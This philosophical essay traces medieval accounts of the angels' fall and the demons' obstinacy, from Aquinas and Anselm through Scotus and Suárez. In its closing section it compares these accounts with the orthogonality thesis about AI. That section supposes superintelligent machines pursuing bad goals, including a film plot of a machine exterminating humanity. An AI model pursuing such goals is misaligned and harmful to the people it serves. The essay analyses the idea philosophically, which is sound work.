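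De Lubac has the stronger case about the general principle, because the opening of the *Summa* article is hard to read any other way. A defender of Garrigou-Lagrange could say that an angel is by nature *capable* of sin but can use this capacity only after a supernatural offer. This would reconcile the texts, although Aquinas does not say it. But De Lubac goes a little too far when he says that happiness, for Aquinas, is always supernatural unless he specifies otherwise and can only be supernatural. Aquinas does allow the angels a lesser, natural happiness, so the later commentators had some basis for the distinction.

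The disagreement affects how much the angels' inattention can explain. If Garrigou-Lagrange is right, an unfallen angel always has the natural law in view, like a carpenter who cannot put his ruler down, so it could overlook only a rule from beyond its nature. A clear enough mind would be safe from sin as long as it dealt only with what it naturally understood. If de Lubac is right, no degree of intelligence could make a creature safe by nature, because its own judgment would never be the final standard for what it ought to want.

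## How did medieval critics who gave the will more independence explain the fall?

In the decades after Aquinas died in 1274, many theologians rejected his view that the first sin came from something the angel failed to consider. They argued that it began in the will, which can decide for itself whether to follow the intellect's judgment. The best known of them, John Duns Scotus, built his account on a dialogue that Anselm of Canterbury had written about two hundred years earlier.

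### An angel with one inclination

Anselm (1033–1109) was a Benedictine monk who became archbishop of Canterbury. In his *On the Fall of the Devil*, a student asks his teacher about a line from Paul, "What do you have that you have not received?" If angels have only what God gives them, the rebels apparently fell because God did not give them the ability to stand firm. Anselm answers that God gave every angel this ability and that some chose not to use it, according to *The Two-Wills Theory in the Franciscan Tradition* (Schumacher, 2024).

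The teacher still has to explain what kind of will could have such an ability and not use it, so he imagines God making an angel one piece at a time.

At first the angel can want things but does not yet want anything. It cannot start wanting by itself, because it would already have to want to do so. God therefore has to give it a first inclination. According to *Why Can't the Devil Get a Second Chance?* (2017), this is an inclination to happiness.

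The teacher then asks whether an angel with only this inclination could want anything else, a thought experiment that *Anselm's 'On the Fall of the Devil' and the Will for Happiness* (2013) discusses. Anselm answers that it could not. Whatever the angel wanted, it would want as a way of being happy. It would want any greater happiness it understood to be possible, even to the point of wanting to be like God, and it would want base pleasures if it could get nothing else. None of this would make it unjust, and wanting something noble would not make it just, because it could not want anything else.

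A more intelligent angel would see greater kinds of happiness and better ways of getting them, but it still would not care whether it ought to have that happiness.

An angel with only an inclination to justice would always want what was right, but it would deserve no credit, since it could not want anything else. The teacher concludes that God must give an angel both this inclination and a desire for happiness if it is to be just or unjust. The inclination to justice limits the desire for happiness but leaves the angel able to exceed that limit.

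Suppose a woman is clearing her late mother's house and finds a ring. Her mother had told her, and nobody else, that it should go to her brother. She wants to keep it, but she also wants to do what is right. If she had only the first desire, she would think only about what she stood to gain or lose. Because she has both, she can keep the ring unjustly or hand it over justly.

Anselm thinks Lucifer wanted some additional happiness that God had not yet given him, though Anselm admits he does not know what it was. Lucifer knew he ought not to want it, but he did not know that God would punish him. Anselm thinks Lucifer could not have chosen as he did if he had been certain of the punishment. The good angels gave up the same happiness for the sake of justice, and God later gave it to them.

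Interpreters disagree about how independent the two inclinations are. Hoffmann writes that on Anselm's view nobody can bypass the will for happiness. Jeffrey Hause, reviewing Hoffmann's book, worries that readers will take this to mean that nobody can choose justice at the expense of advantage, though the good angels did. He accepts that, for Anselm, nobody can be happy without being just, but denies that willing justice entails willing happiness. If everyone who acted justly did so only to be happy, Lucifer's sin would look like a mistake about how to be happy, and the fault would again lie in his intellect.

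### The Paris condemnation of 1277

Anselm knew almost nothing of Aristotle's ethics. By the 1260s Aristotle dominated the teaching of philosophy at Paris, and some theologians disliked what his followers said about choice. On 7 March 1277 the bishop of Paris, Stephen Tempier, banned 219 theses that members of the university's arts faculty had been discussing.

Tempier issued his condemnation three years to the day after Aquinas died. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Condemnation of 1277* (2003) notes that historians still disagree about Tempier's motives and targets, so the date alone does not show that he was aiming at Aquinas. The pope had written to Tempier in January, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry says Tempier may already have been preparing his list when the letter came. Such lists were fairly common, with about sixteen issued at the university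 in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries.

More than a sixth of the theses concerned angels, which the philosophers called "intelligences". Williams, in *John Duns Scotus*, counts another sixteen about the will and its freedom, many of which made the will depend on the intellect. According to one of these, the soul can do otherwise only because it knows opposites. According to another, the will necessarily pursues whatever reason firmly believes and cannot hold back from what reason dictates.

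Tempier also condemned the claim that if reason is right, the will is right. He objected that knowledge would then be enough to make a will upright, and nobody would need grace. The demons are a counterexample if their reason is right and their will is not. Aquinas could accept the claim only because he held that a demon's practical reasoning always goes wrong somewhere.

Hoffmann identifies two worries behind the hostility to Aristotle's account of choice. The first was that it threatened freedom, since we do not control what seems best to us. The second was that a bad choice caused by a miscalculation looks like a mistake, whereas a sin is voluntary. In an interview with Catholic University, he applies the second worry to Lucifer, asking how anyone can blame him for wanting what he thought was best.

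The ban made it risky to say that the intellect compels the will, but a theologian could still hold that every bad choice involves a fault in thinking. In about 1285 the Paris masters of theology conceded that there is no malice in the will without some error or lack of knowledge in reason, but they disagreed about whether the malice or the fault in reason comes first.

### Henry of Ghent and the servant with the lamp

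Henry of Ghent, a theologian at Paris, had helped Tempier draw up the list. He compares the intellect to a servant carrying a lamp at night in front of his master, the will. The master needs the light to see, but he decides where to go and can tell the servant to turn round.

Henry therefore held that nobody can want something without knowing about it, but that this knowledge does not cause the wanting. The will can choose a lesser good even when the intellect has judged another good to be better.

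Hoffmann places Henry among the writers who held that the angels' will went wrong before their thinking did. Henry could accept what the masters had conceded because he agreed that error accompanies a bad will, but he thought the bad will caused the error.

The woman with the ring might behave this way. She knows perfectly well that it belongs to her brother, but she sets her heart on keeping it, and by evening she has remembered that he never cared for jewellery and that their mother was often confused towards the end. Her reasoning has become bad only because she had already decided to keep the ring.

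A passion, such as a strong desire, might explain why a human being made a particular choice. The angels had no passions, so Henry can say only that Lucifer chose the lesser good, not that a passion clouded his judgment or pushed his will.

### Scotus on advantage and justice

John Duns Scotus (c. 1266–1308), a Franciscan, belonged to a generation that grew up after the condemnation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Duns Scotus* dates the start of his theological studies at Oxford to about 1290. Lucas Buch, in a Spanish review of Hoffmann's book, writes that Scotus corrected and developed Henry's voluntarism.

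Scotus adopts Anselm's two inclinations, which he calls the affection for advantage and the affection for justice. The first draws the will as strongly as possible towards whatever will benefit it, and the second restrains the first. Scotus insists that they are the same will, considered in two ways. If the will were only an appetite that follows the intellect, it would always go towards the best thing the intellect showed it, much as sight is drawn to the best thing in view. But the will is also free, so it can hold back from that thing altogether or want it less intensely.

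He also reworks Anselm's thought experiment about an angel with only the affection for advantage. Such an angel would have an intellect, but its desires would follow its thoughts as an animal's desires follow its senses. It would not be free, so it could not sin, however much it wanted for itself.

This amounts to a criticism of Aquinas, who defines the will as an intellectual appetite. If Scotus is right, Anselm's unfinished angel has just such a will. Aquinas can reasonably answer that the will tends towards the good in general, which includes justice as well as private advantage, so an appetite that follows the intellect need not be selfish. But Scotus would still object that such a will cannot refuse what the intellect finally judges best.

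Scotus thinks Lucifer's sin began with excessive self-love, which led him to want happiness immoderately. Happiness is good, but an angel can want it too intensely, too soon, or without doing anything to merit it. The last is close to Aquinas's view that Lucifer wanted to reach happiness by his own power. Scotus thinks this first desire for happiness resembles lust more than pride, although the lust is purely spiritual.

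Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, Chapter 3, "Eudaemonism," Section 3.2.2*, a summary of part of a book by the philosopher John Hare, explains the sin by distinguishing three kinds of love. A creature can love God without any thought of itself, love being united with God, or love the satisfaction that this union brings. Lucifer began with the second, which is good in itself, but came to love the union too much as an advantage to himself.

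None of this requires Lucifer to have believed anything false or overlooked anything. He could have known that God deserved more love than he himself did, kept this clearly in mind, and still put himself first. Garrigou-Lagrange writes in *The Angelic Will* that, for Scotus, the will can sin without any error or lack of consideration in the intellect, and no act of an angel's will is necessary, not even its natural love of God.

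Duns Scotus takes up the same issue outside the discussion of angels in *Ordinatio I/D1/Q4*, where he asks whether the will must enjoy its final end as soon as the intellect grasps it. The first argument that it must comes from the Persian philosopher Avicenna, who defined pleasure as the union of one suitable thing with another. The argument is that the final end always suits the will, so uniting them should always produce enjoyment. Scotus disagrees. He thinks the will cannot want misery for its own sake but can decline to will even happiness.

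Some scholars object to calling Scotus a voluntarist because he gives reasons such an important place. *Duns Escoto y la voluntad* argues that the word is too ambiguous for a philosophical doctrine and that distinguishing the natural side of the will from its free side is more useful. Still, Scotus is a voluntarist in the usual sense.

Scotus credits the two inclinations to Anselm, but Schumacher thinks Scotus changed Anselm's theory a great deal. She finds something closer to Scotus's version in John of La Rochelle, a Franciscan who wrote in the 1230s and credited the idea to John of Damascus. John of La Rochelle already described a natural will that pursues its own good and a higher will that moderates it.

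The change affects what a demon has lost. For Anselm, justice was a gift that the rebels threw away and could not recover by themselves. They were left with only the desire for happiness, rather like the angel in the thought experiment, except that they were to blame. For Scotus, the affection for justice in its most basic sense is the freedom of the will, which an angel has by nature. Scotus's demons therefore keep their freedom as well as their intellect, and he has to look outside their nature to explain why they never repent.

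### Godfrey of Fontaines

Godfrey of Fontaines became a master of theology at Paris in about 1285. He later argued that the bishop of Paris ought to correct some of the articles in Tempier's condemnation.

Godfrey's main argument against Henry comes from Aristotle's physics. Nothing can move itself, because it would have to give itself something it did not yet have. Just as cold water can't heat itself, a will that does not yet want something can't make itself want it. Something else has to move the will, and for Godfrey that is the object as the intellect presents it.

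For Godfrey, the will could go wrong only if the intellect had first presented the object wrongly. Hoffmann therefore treats him as a strict intellectualist. On this theory, Lucifer could use his will to change how things appeared to him only if an earlier appearance had already moved it to do so. However far back we trace these causes, something outside his will seems to have determined what he did.

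Godfrey, Aquinas and Scotus would explain differently why the woman kept the ring. Godfrey would say that keeping it came to look better to her than giving it away. Aquinas would say that she thought about how much she would like the ring and did not consider her mother's wishes as she chose. Scotus would allow that she may have had her mother's wishes clearly in mind, judged that she ought to follow them, and kept the ring anyway.

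| | What went wrong first in the angel | Does the sin require a fault in thinking? | What the view finds hardest to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aquinas | It chose without considering the rule it should have followed | Yes, but inattention is enough | Why some angels considered the rule and others did not |
| Scotus | It wanted its own happiness immoderately | No | Why it preferred advantage when it could see that justice was better |
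| Godfrey | Its intellect presented the object in a defective way | Yes, before the bad choice | How it could have controlled what its intellect presented |

According to Hause, voluntarists have trouble explaining how the will can move itself, and intellectualists have trouble explaining why natural causes do not determine the intellect and, through it, the will. Some theologians, such as Giles of Rome, looked for a middle position.

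### Is a choice against one's best judgment arbitrary?

Garrigou-Lagrange thinks Scotus confused freedom with impulse. If Lucifer saw that obedience was better and his will did not follow, it seems that nothing guided his choice. It would then be more like a twitch than a decision, and it would be strange to punish anyone for it.

Wood (2015), in *Anselm of Canterbury on the fall of the devil*, separates the "hard problem" of how the devil's choice could be free and morally significant from the "harder problem" of how it could have seemed rational to the devil himself. Someone can solve the first without solving the second. Scotus, for example, gives Lucifer plenty of freedom, but that freedom does not explain why the choice made sense to him.

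Scotus can answer part of this with the two inclinations. Lucifer had a reason for what he did, because he wanted happiness, and happiness is worth wanting. The woman who keeps the ring also has a reason, since the ring is beautiful. Both had a better reason to do something else, but a choice can be worse than the alternative and still be made for a reason.

But this does not explain why Lucifer acted on the worse reason. Scotus thinks there is nothing further to explain. The only answer to why the will willed one thing and not the other is that it is a will, just as the only answer to why heat heats is that it is heat. Scotus calls a statement of this kind "immediate", meaning that no further fact explains why the will does what it does. The statement about the will is also contingent, unlike the one about heat, because the will could have done otherwise. He adds, following Aristotle, that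 only a badly educated person demands a proof of everything.

Scotus also denies that an undetermined will must be random. The will can go either way, he argues, because it has more than enough power to do either, and it determines its own choice. Clay can become a cup or a bowl for a different reason: it has no shape of its own, so something else has to determine which it becomes.

This is a good answer to the charge that the choice merely happened to Lucifer. It answers Wood's harder problem less well, since Lucifer could make the choice himself and still have no good answer to why he chose as he did. Anselm had reached the same point in his dialogue, where the student asks why the devil wanted what he should not have wanted, and the teacher replies that he did so only because he willed it.

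Wood tries to go further by modeling the devil's choice with consumer preference theory, which economists use to describe how buyers rank different combinations of goods. Barnwell replies that the model undermines itself, reintroduces the harder problem unnoticed, and finally collapses into the hard problem as well.

Hoffmann thinks every medieval theory he studies leaves something unexplained. Hause disputes this for John of Pouilly, an intellectualist who traced the bad will to negligence. Hoffmann objects that nothing directly causes the negligence, so it is "at bottom unexplainable". Hause answers that Pouilly thought he had explained it through indirect causes, and that Hoffmann has only raised questions about whether the explanation leaves the person in control. Hause may well be right about Pouilly, but an explanation that leaves out control would not justify blaming the devil.

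So the charge of arbitrariness applies to Aquinas as well as Scotus, since Aquinas leaves the angel's inattention unexplained. The point where Scotus stops explaining is harder to accept, though his account makes it easier to blame the angel. Most people would think worse of the woman who kept the ring with her mother's wishes in mind than of one who had not thought about them.

### How far apart are intelligence and goodness?

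Scotus separates intelligence from good will more sharply than Godfrey or Aquinas. On Godfrey's theory, an angel that understood its choice perfectly would be certain to choose well. Aquinas held that knowing the rule is not enough, but that an angel that also considered it properly while choosing would not have sinned as Lucifer did. Scotus held that an angel could do both and still choose badly, because the will can prefer its own advantage.

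Scotus went further than most of his contemporaries in accepting what Hoffmann calls "clear-eyed evildoing", which means doing wrong in full awareness that it is wrong and that it will harm oneself. Hoffmann finds that most medieval authors did not think this possible. Even Henry expected a bad will to bring some error with it. Scotus still did not make the will indifferent to goodness, because he thought the affection for justice belonged to it by nature.

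All of these thinkers can accept that the demons kept their natural knowledge, because none of their explanations requires the angel to have lost any. Scotus can accept it most easily, since his explanation requires no fault in the intellect. Aquinas's requires only that the angel failed to use knowledge it had. Godfrey's does require defective thinking, but a defect in one act of thought doesn't remove a power or existing knowledge.

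Aquinas and Scotus would disagree more about what goes on in a demon's mind when it does wrong now. On Aquinas's account, a demon that torments Job must be thinking badly about what it is doing, whereas on Scotus's it could be thinking perfectly well.

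## Why does the demons' knowledge not lead them to repent?

The Church taught that no demon would ever repent, though the demons seem better placed to do so than a human sinner. People often give up a bad course of action once they understand it and it starts to hurt, as a gambler might after losing his house and working out his losses. According to Aquinas, the demons know they have sinned, they want happiness and do not have it, and no craving clouds their thinking. They have also had a very long time to think it over.

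Dowd (2011), in *A problem for Aquinas's explanation of demonic obstinacy*, mentions two explanations from other theologians. Gregory the Great thought God does not restore the demons because they sinned more seriously than human beings did. Bonaventure, a Franciscan contemporary of Aquinas, thought each kind of creature has a certain period to repent, and that the demons' period has run out. Dowd finds Bonaventure's answer unsatisfying, and it does not explain why the period was so short.

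In *The Punishment Of The Demons*, Aquinas attributes the demons' failure to repent to their condition rather than to the seriousness of their sin. He quotes John of Damascus, an eighth-century monk, who wrote that the fall is to angels what death is to human beings. Christians believed that God could forgive even the worst human sins before death, but no mortal sin after it, so the change at death must be in the sinner's condition. Aquinas thinks the same is true of the fall, but the comparison does not explain what about the demons' condition keeps them from repenting.

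### Why an angel does not change its mind

Aquinas begins with the principle that how a will moves depends on how the mind guiding it knows. An animal senses particular things, so it wants particular things. A being with an intellect can grasp goodness in general, so it can also want it. If angels and human beings know things differently, their wills should also hold on to things differently.

Aquinas thinks demons do not repent because an angel's will holds to its choice as firmly as its intellect holds to what it knows. Human beings reason from one point to the next and can end up on either side of a question, so a human will can let go of what it has chosen. An angel knows things without reasoning its way to them and does not change its mind, just as we see that a whole is greater than its part. The angel can go either way before it chooses, but not afterwards, which is also why the good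 angels never fall.

In a passage of *De veritate* quoted in *Aquinas on the Fixity of the Will After Death* (Feser, 2023), Aquinas denies that an angel can reverse a choice in three ways that humans can. A man who stops speaking to an old friend after a quarrel about money may change his mind because his anger cools, because he misses their Sunday walks, or because he finds a receipt proving that the friend had paid him. In his view, an angel has no passions to cool and no second appetite to oppose the first. It also does not reach its judgments by reasoning, so it cannot go back over the steps and find a mistake.

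Aquinas argues in *On Evil* that the demons still have free choice, meaning the ability to choose between different things. He denies that this has to include the ability to choose evil or to change one's mind, since God has free choice and can do neither. A demon can still decide which of two people to tempt, though it will sin either way. One objector says that a demon can return to the good if it wants to, just as a man can run if he wants to. Aquinas answers that the demon cannot want to. Another objector says that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Aquinas compares the demon to a drunkard, who is partly to blame for what he does because he chose to get drunk.

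On this account, a demon cannot correct its will because its intellect is so good. Aquinas considers step-by-step reasoning a weakness, but it also allows human beings to reconsider. In *The Angelic Will*, Garrigou-Lagrange writes that if someone told a demon there was something it had not foreseen, it would answer, "Surely I foresaw it."

Feser thinks the demons' inability to repent has less to do with their intelligence than with their lack of a body. Aquinas believed that human souls also become unable to repent at death, and in the *Summa contra Gentiles* he explains this mainly by their separation from the body, with its passions and habits. Even an unintelligent person's will would then be as fixed as Lucifer's. Aquinas did think that souls know things in a more angelic way after death, so intelligence may still play some part. But if Feser is right, a mind can repent only while it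 has a body, however intelligent it is.

The theologian David Bentley Hart objects that if a will without a body cannot change, the angels could never have made even their first choice. Feser replies that choosing a goal for the first time is different from exchanging one goal for another.

### The thought the angel left out

In Garrigou-Lagrange's account, the demon had foreseen everything. But Aquinas explained the first sin by Lucifer's failure to consider that the happiness he wanted had to come from God. If Lucifer didn't consider this when he chose, it seems he could consider it later and change his mind. Aquinas cannot say that angels have no later thoughts, because his explanation of this failure depends on their thinking of different things one after another.

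In *On Evil*, Aquinas makes a more limited claim than Garrigou-Lagrange. He says angels already know everything they can know *by nature*, and their wills are therefore fixed about natural things. But Lucifer's choice concerned a happiness beyond nature. To cover this case, Aquinas adds that a thing receives whatever it is given in a way that suits its own nature. An angel holds firmly to what it knows naturally, so it should hold just as firmly to a choice about grace.

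This step is doubtful, because the demons seem to change their minds about supernatural matters, as they did about who Christ was. Yet Aquinas says in *On Evil* that demons would stick to any falsehood they had accepted, as they stick to evil. He could answer that their opinions about Christ were only guesses. But then an angel could revise some of its thinking about supernatural things, and Aquinas would have to show why it could not also revise the thinking behind its first choice.

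Lucifer has also very likely thought of what he left out. Aquinas says that the devil still wants what he wanted when he sinned but no longer believes he can get it. Aquinas compares him to a man who decides to commit a murder, loses the power to do it, and still wishes he had done it. Lucifer has apparently learned that he cannot reach that happiness by himself, but he still wants to.

Aquinas gives a reason in another reply for why the demons do not repent. They understand that God, as the source of natural goodness, is better than they are, but they do not see that he is also better as the source of supernatural goodness, because they remain in the wickedness of their first choice.

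If a demon now knows what it once overlooked but gives it no weight because its will is wicked, a reminder would not help. Its will, rather than inattention, would be holding its judgment in place. Similarly, a man reminded of a friend's wedding he forgot may be sorry, or he may decide that it was not worth going to. In the second case, his bad memory is no longer the problem. Hoffmann (2020), in *Necessary (and Free?) Obstinacy*, says that Aquinas traces the demons' obstinacy to their fixed way of knowing, whereas Henry of Ghent traces it to the force of their will. Aquinas seems to need some of Henry's explanation as well.

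Feser's explanation keeps the emphasis on the intellect. When the angel failed to attend to the truth about grace, it settled on the wrong ultimate end, and it has judged everything else by that end ever since. A man traveling to San Francisco may decide to take the bus when he learns that it is much cheaper than flying, because the bus will still get him there. A demon can likewise change its plans, but it has no higher goal that would give it a reason to abandon its ultimate end. If it later thinks about its need for grace, it judges that fact by the end it has already chosen.

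Feser says that giving up an ultimate end would involve a contradiction. But only having two ultimate ends at once would be contradictory. Replacing one with another would not be, though something would have to cause the change. Feser thinks an angel has no new information or rival appetite to cause it. Yet Aquinas says that demons go on learning, both from experience and from the good angels.

A demon could also judge its choice by its natural desire to be happy, since that choice has made it miserable. Feser himself says that people pursue an ultimate end because they think it will bring happiness, and a demon could presumably notice that its own end has not. Aquinas might answer that the demon blames God for its misery. That is believable, but its wicked will would again be stopping it from drawing the obvious conclusion.

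### Why does God not turn them back?

Aquinas explains the demons' failure to repent by their lack of grace as well as by the angel's psychology. He says in *On Evil* that something outside a person can change the will, as when God's grace turns a human sinner back to the good. God gives the demons no such grace, because their time of testing ended with their first choice. Aquinas admits that God could turn their wills by his absolute power, but says this would not suit their nature.

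Aquinas had put more weight on God's decision in *De veritate*, where he calls divine justice the "first and principal" cause of the demons' obstinacy. He mentions the argument that nobody else caused their fall, so nobody else should help them recover from it. This argument fits Lucifer better than the lesser demons, who sinned at his suggestion. In the *Summa*, an objector argues that someone else should therefore be able to rescue the lesser demons, as Christ rescued human beings. Aquinas replies only that someone else's suggestion is not the whole reason human sin can be forgiven.

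Dowd points out that human sinners cannot turn back by themselves either. Aquinas believed this, and also that grace restores them. So even if Aquinas has shown that demons cannot repent on their own, he still has to explain why grace does not restore them too. Dowd suggests that Aquinas could appeal to consent. God moves each creature according to its nature, and a human adult has to accept grace freely. A demon cannot make the new judgment needed to accept grace, so God would have to override its will.

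Dowd proposes a way round this. Christians believe that God the Son united himself to a human body and soul, so that the choices of Christ's human will were God the Son's own choices. God could apparently unite a demon to a human body and soul in the same way. The human will could accept grace on the demon's behalf, and God could then heal the angelic will with the demon's consent.

A follower of Aquinas might say that the human soul would share the demon's knowledge and become just as fixed, but Dowd sees no reason why it must. He also considers the reply that Christ died to pay humanity's debt, so a reformed demon would still owe its own. That might explain why God does not save the demons, but it would not show that they cannot repent. Dowd has since changed his interpretation of Aquinas, but his objection still makes it hard to see how the demons' way of thinking could fully explain their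 failure to repent if God can change or work around it.

### Origen's hope for the demons

Origen, a third-century theologian from Alexandria, reportedly imagined demons returning to God by becoming human. *Obstinacy in Suárez's Demonology* (Braekman, 2023) quotes a letter in which Jerome says that, in Origen's scheme, any willing demon could live in a human body, suffer for a while, and regain its place among the angels. Jerome was denouncing Origen's errors, so he is not a neutral witness. Origen's followers were still controversial in the sixth century, when the emperor Justinian condemned anyone who said that the demons' punishment would end.

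Aquinas takes Origen to mean that every created will except Christ's can always turn towards good or evil. He objects that if this allows demons to return to good, it also allows the saints in heaven to fall, and nobody can be perfectly happy while that remains possible. Augustine had already complained that Origen's mercy to the damned left the saints worse off.

This is a good objection to the general principle, but someone could hold that only the demons can change. Suárez, who rejects Origen's view, says that the good angels cannot stop loving God because they see a goodness too great to refuse, whereas weakness and misery bind the demons' wills to evil. Given this difference, a theologian could think that the good angels will never fall and still hope that Lucifer will repent. To argue against this more modest hope, Aquinas would have to rely on Scripture's references to everlasting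 punishment and on his claim that angels never change their minds.

### Scotus and Suárez on the loss of grace

Scotus and Suárez rejected that claim. According to Garrigou-Lagrange, both thought that the demons committed many mortal sins and could have repented after any of them, including the first, until God decided to stop giving them the grace of conversion. In *Angelic Merit And Demerit*, he connects this view with their belief that angels think in steps and so can revise their judgments much as we can.

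This account avoids the problem about inattention. Lucifer could later remember and perfectly understand everything he had failed to consider, but still not return to God without grace. His intelligence would neither cause nor cure his obstinacy. But God now seems more responsible for it. On Aquinas's account, the demons make their own return impossible when they choose, while on this one God makes it impossible later, when some of them might still have come back.

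Scotus explained God's part differently in different lectures. Sometimes he says only that God withholds the grace without which no act has merit. But Hoffmann reports that Scotus also makes God the cause of the demons' immoderate self-love, and that other Franciscans went at least as far. Peter Auriol thought that God causes a habit of wickedness in them, and William of Ockham allowed that God causes them to hate him. Aquinas would have rejected these explanations, since he says God leaves the demons in their state by not giving grace, and does not cause or preserve their wickedness.

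Suárez is closer to Aquinas on this point. He traces the demons' obstinacy partly to the weakness of a created will left to its own strength. He also thinks God would forgive any demon that truly repented, so they must be unable to repent. According to Braekman, Suárez also argues that the demons' guilt lasts forever and so deserves a punishment that lasts forever. This argument is somewhat circular, because the guilt lasts only while the demons do not repent, and their inability to repent is part of the punishment.

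### Sorry, but not for the sin

The demons suffer, but their suffering does not change them. Aquinas says that sorrow, in a being without a body, is the will's resistance to the way things are. Demons are sorry that they lack happiness, that some people are saved, and that God so often stops them from doing what they want. In Luke's Gospel, they beg Jesus not to send them into the abyss because, Aquinas explains, they would hate to be somewhere they could no longer hurt people.

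A demon may regret its sin, but only for the punishment it brought, and such regret gives it little reason to repent. Similarly, a gambler who is sorry only that he lost his house may just look for a better system. To repent, he would have to regret having gambled with it. Aquinas says in *On Evil* that a demon cannot properly acknowledge its fault, because understanding the sin as a culpable evil and rejecting it would already be a change of will.

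Even when a demon does something good, such as telling the truth, it does so for a bad end. It might truthfully warn a merchant that his partner is stealing from him, hoping the merchant will kill the partner.

Scotus, at least as Suárez understood him, thought a demon's will keeps its natural freedom after the fall, so the demon can sometimes perform a morally good act, however strong its malice. Suárez thought this contradicted the claim that the demons are obstinate. He argued that a good act has to be done *because* it is good, and that demons do everything out of love for themselves. In his view, they are free only to choose between different evils.

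Scotus's view fits more easily with the teaching that the demons kept their natural powers. If freedom to choose the good is one of those powers, Suárez needs to explain why a demon never uses it. He answers that using it is "morally" impossible for a will in such a wretched state, meaning that it never happens.

The demons' misery depends partly on what they continue to will. Costa (2020), in *Les démons pèchent-ils toujours?*, finds a paradox in several theologians from Aquinas to Ockham: a damned being freely causes, at least in part, the act of will that punishes it, yet would like to be free of that act.

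## Is this the same claim as the thesis that intelligence and goals are independent?

A demon knows a great deal, plans well and never gives up a goal that makes it miserable. Philosophers who worry about artificial intelligence have imagined similar agents. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the best-known statement of the idea, which he called the orthogonality thesis.

Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Most people don't want money in this way. On this view, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or only to make as many paperclips as possible.

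Bostrom defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which doesn't depend on whether the agent's ends are worth pursuing. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains unless they will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom doesn't take a side on this, but points out that the man could still be superb at getting what he wants, and would then count as intelligent.

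Aquinas meant more by "intellect" than the ability to plan. An intellect in his sense grasps what things are, can recognise goodness in general, and always comes with a will. Bostrom and Aquinas could therefore agree about how well a demon plans and still disagree about whether a paperclip maximiser has an intellect.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one in *Orthogonality Thesis*. He supposes that aliens offer us a fortune for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. In the weak form of the thesis, an agent could do the same work simply because it wants paperclips. In the strong form, this agent also needs no special flaw, such as an inability to notice that paperclips are pointless, so it could plan as well as we would for the money.

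Discussions of the thesis often run together four different claims:

1. A very intelligent agent can have a bad will.
2. A very intelligent agent can have almost any goal at all.
3. Knowing what is morally right does not ensure that an agent will do it.
4. Very intelligent agents are likely to have bad goals.

Bostrom's thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal. This implies that an intelligent agent can have a bad will, because some of those goals would be bad, but not how common such agents are. Defenders of the thesis usually add that an agent can know what is right without being moved to do it, to answer people who expect a clever enough machine to find out what is right and do it.

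### Can a very intelligent agent have a bad will?

Aquinas thought a very intelligent creature could have a bad goal, and that the most intelligent creature of all, the highest angel, probably did. John of Damascus had held that the first angel to sin belonged to the lower order that looked after the earth. In *The Malice Of The Angels With Regard To Sin*, Aquinas concedes that the higher angels were, if anything, less prone to sin, because they had a stronger inclination towards God, but says they also had more to be proud of. He thinks the angels sinned by free choice and not because they were prone to it, so he gives more weight to the motive, which was pride, and the highest angel had the most reason for it.

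Nothing holds an angel back, so it puts its whole strength into whatever it does, good or bad. Lucifer was the strongest angel, so when he fell he became the most wicked. Aquinas adds that this view fits better with free will, which "in every degree of creature can be turned to evil". Without grace, then, no amount of intelligence guarantees a good will.

A reader who doubts that angels exist gets no evidence from the case of the demons about which minds are really possible. But the case is a problem for the people who argue from Christian premises that a superior mind would have to be good.

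### The Christian argument against the thesis

Gonçalo Costa, in *Mind-like Machinery and Godlike Mind*, takes up the familiar film plot in which a machine becomes far more intelligent than its makers and decides to wipe them out. Costa teaches Thomist philosophy, and he thinks the plot makes no sense. His argument has five steps:

1. Reason can grasp moral truths as well as facts.
2. One of these truths is that exterminating the human race is evil, which a healthy person can simply see.
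3. A mind superior to ours would see this more clearly than we do.
4. The will follows what the intellect judges good, unless passions dominate it.
5. So a truly superior mind would never exterminate us.

Costa makes this argument only for the sake of discussion, because he thinks a machine could not have an intellect. He blames the film plot on voluntarism. Screenwriters imagine a will that simply wants what it wants, and an intellect that only works out how to get it.

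Costa also complains that if the most intelligent being would choose extermination, then Hitler's conclusions were more rational than those of the Allies. Bostrom's thesis doesn't imply this. A burglar who opens a difficult safe is good at opening safes, but that doesn't mean he was right to open it. Costa's definition of "intelligence" includes seeing what is good, so part of his conclusion comes from his definition. Yudkowsky's practical answer to such definitions is that if an agent can build a structure around a star to collect its energy, refusing to call it intelligent won't make it less powerful.

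The demons are a more awkward problem for Costa, because he accepts Aquinas's authority. Lucifer had a mind far superior to ours and no passions to dominate it, and he knew that God was the source of his existence. By Costa's reasoning, he should have seen that he ought to submit to God and then done so. The argument seems to prove that no angel ever fell. Costa does not discuss the demons, though Aquinas devoted two questions of the *Summa* to their sin and punishment.

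Redding concludes that "intelligence itself is alignment". He relies mainly on the theologian David Bentley Hart, who writes that the better a rational will knows the good, the more it longs for it. Redding also points to the end of Dante's *Divine Comedy*, where the poet sees God and finds that his desires already move in harmony with God's love. Redding does discuss demons, and admits that Satan "should not have been possible" in a world where intelligence is alignment.

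He answers that Satan is not a superintelligence and has more in common with an animal, a virus or a parasite. He cites the biblical scholar N. T. Wright, who calls Satan "sub-personal", and the critic René Girard, who denied that Satan has any real being of his own. Dante's Satan is a monster trapped in ice, which he keeps frozen by beating his wings.

Redding presents this as something close to a consensus, but Augustine, Aquinas, Scotus and Suárez all treated the devil as a person with a powerful mind. Dante's monster does not help Redding much either, because even if Satan is mindless now, the traditional story is that he was a brilliant angel when he made the choice that ruined him. If intelligence and goodness are linked as Redding claims, that choice should have been impossible. Redding could follow Girard and deny that Satan was ever a brilliant angel, but he would then be defending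 the link by dropping a large part of the tradition he appeals to.

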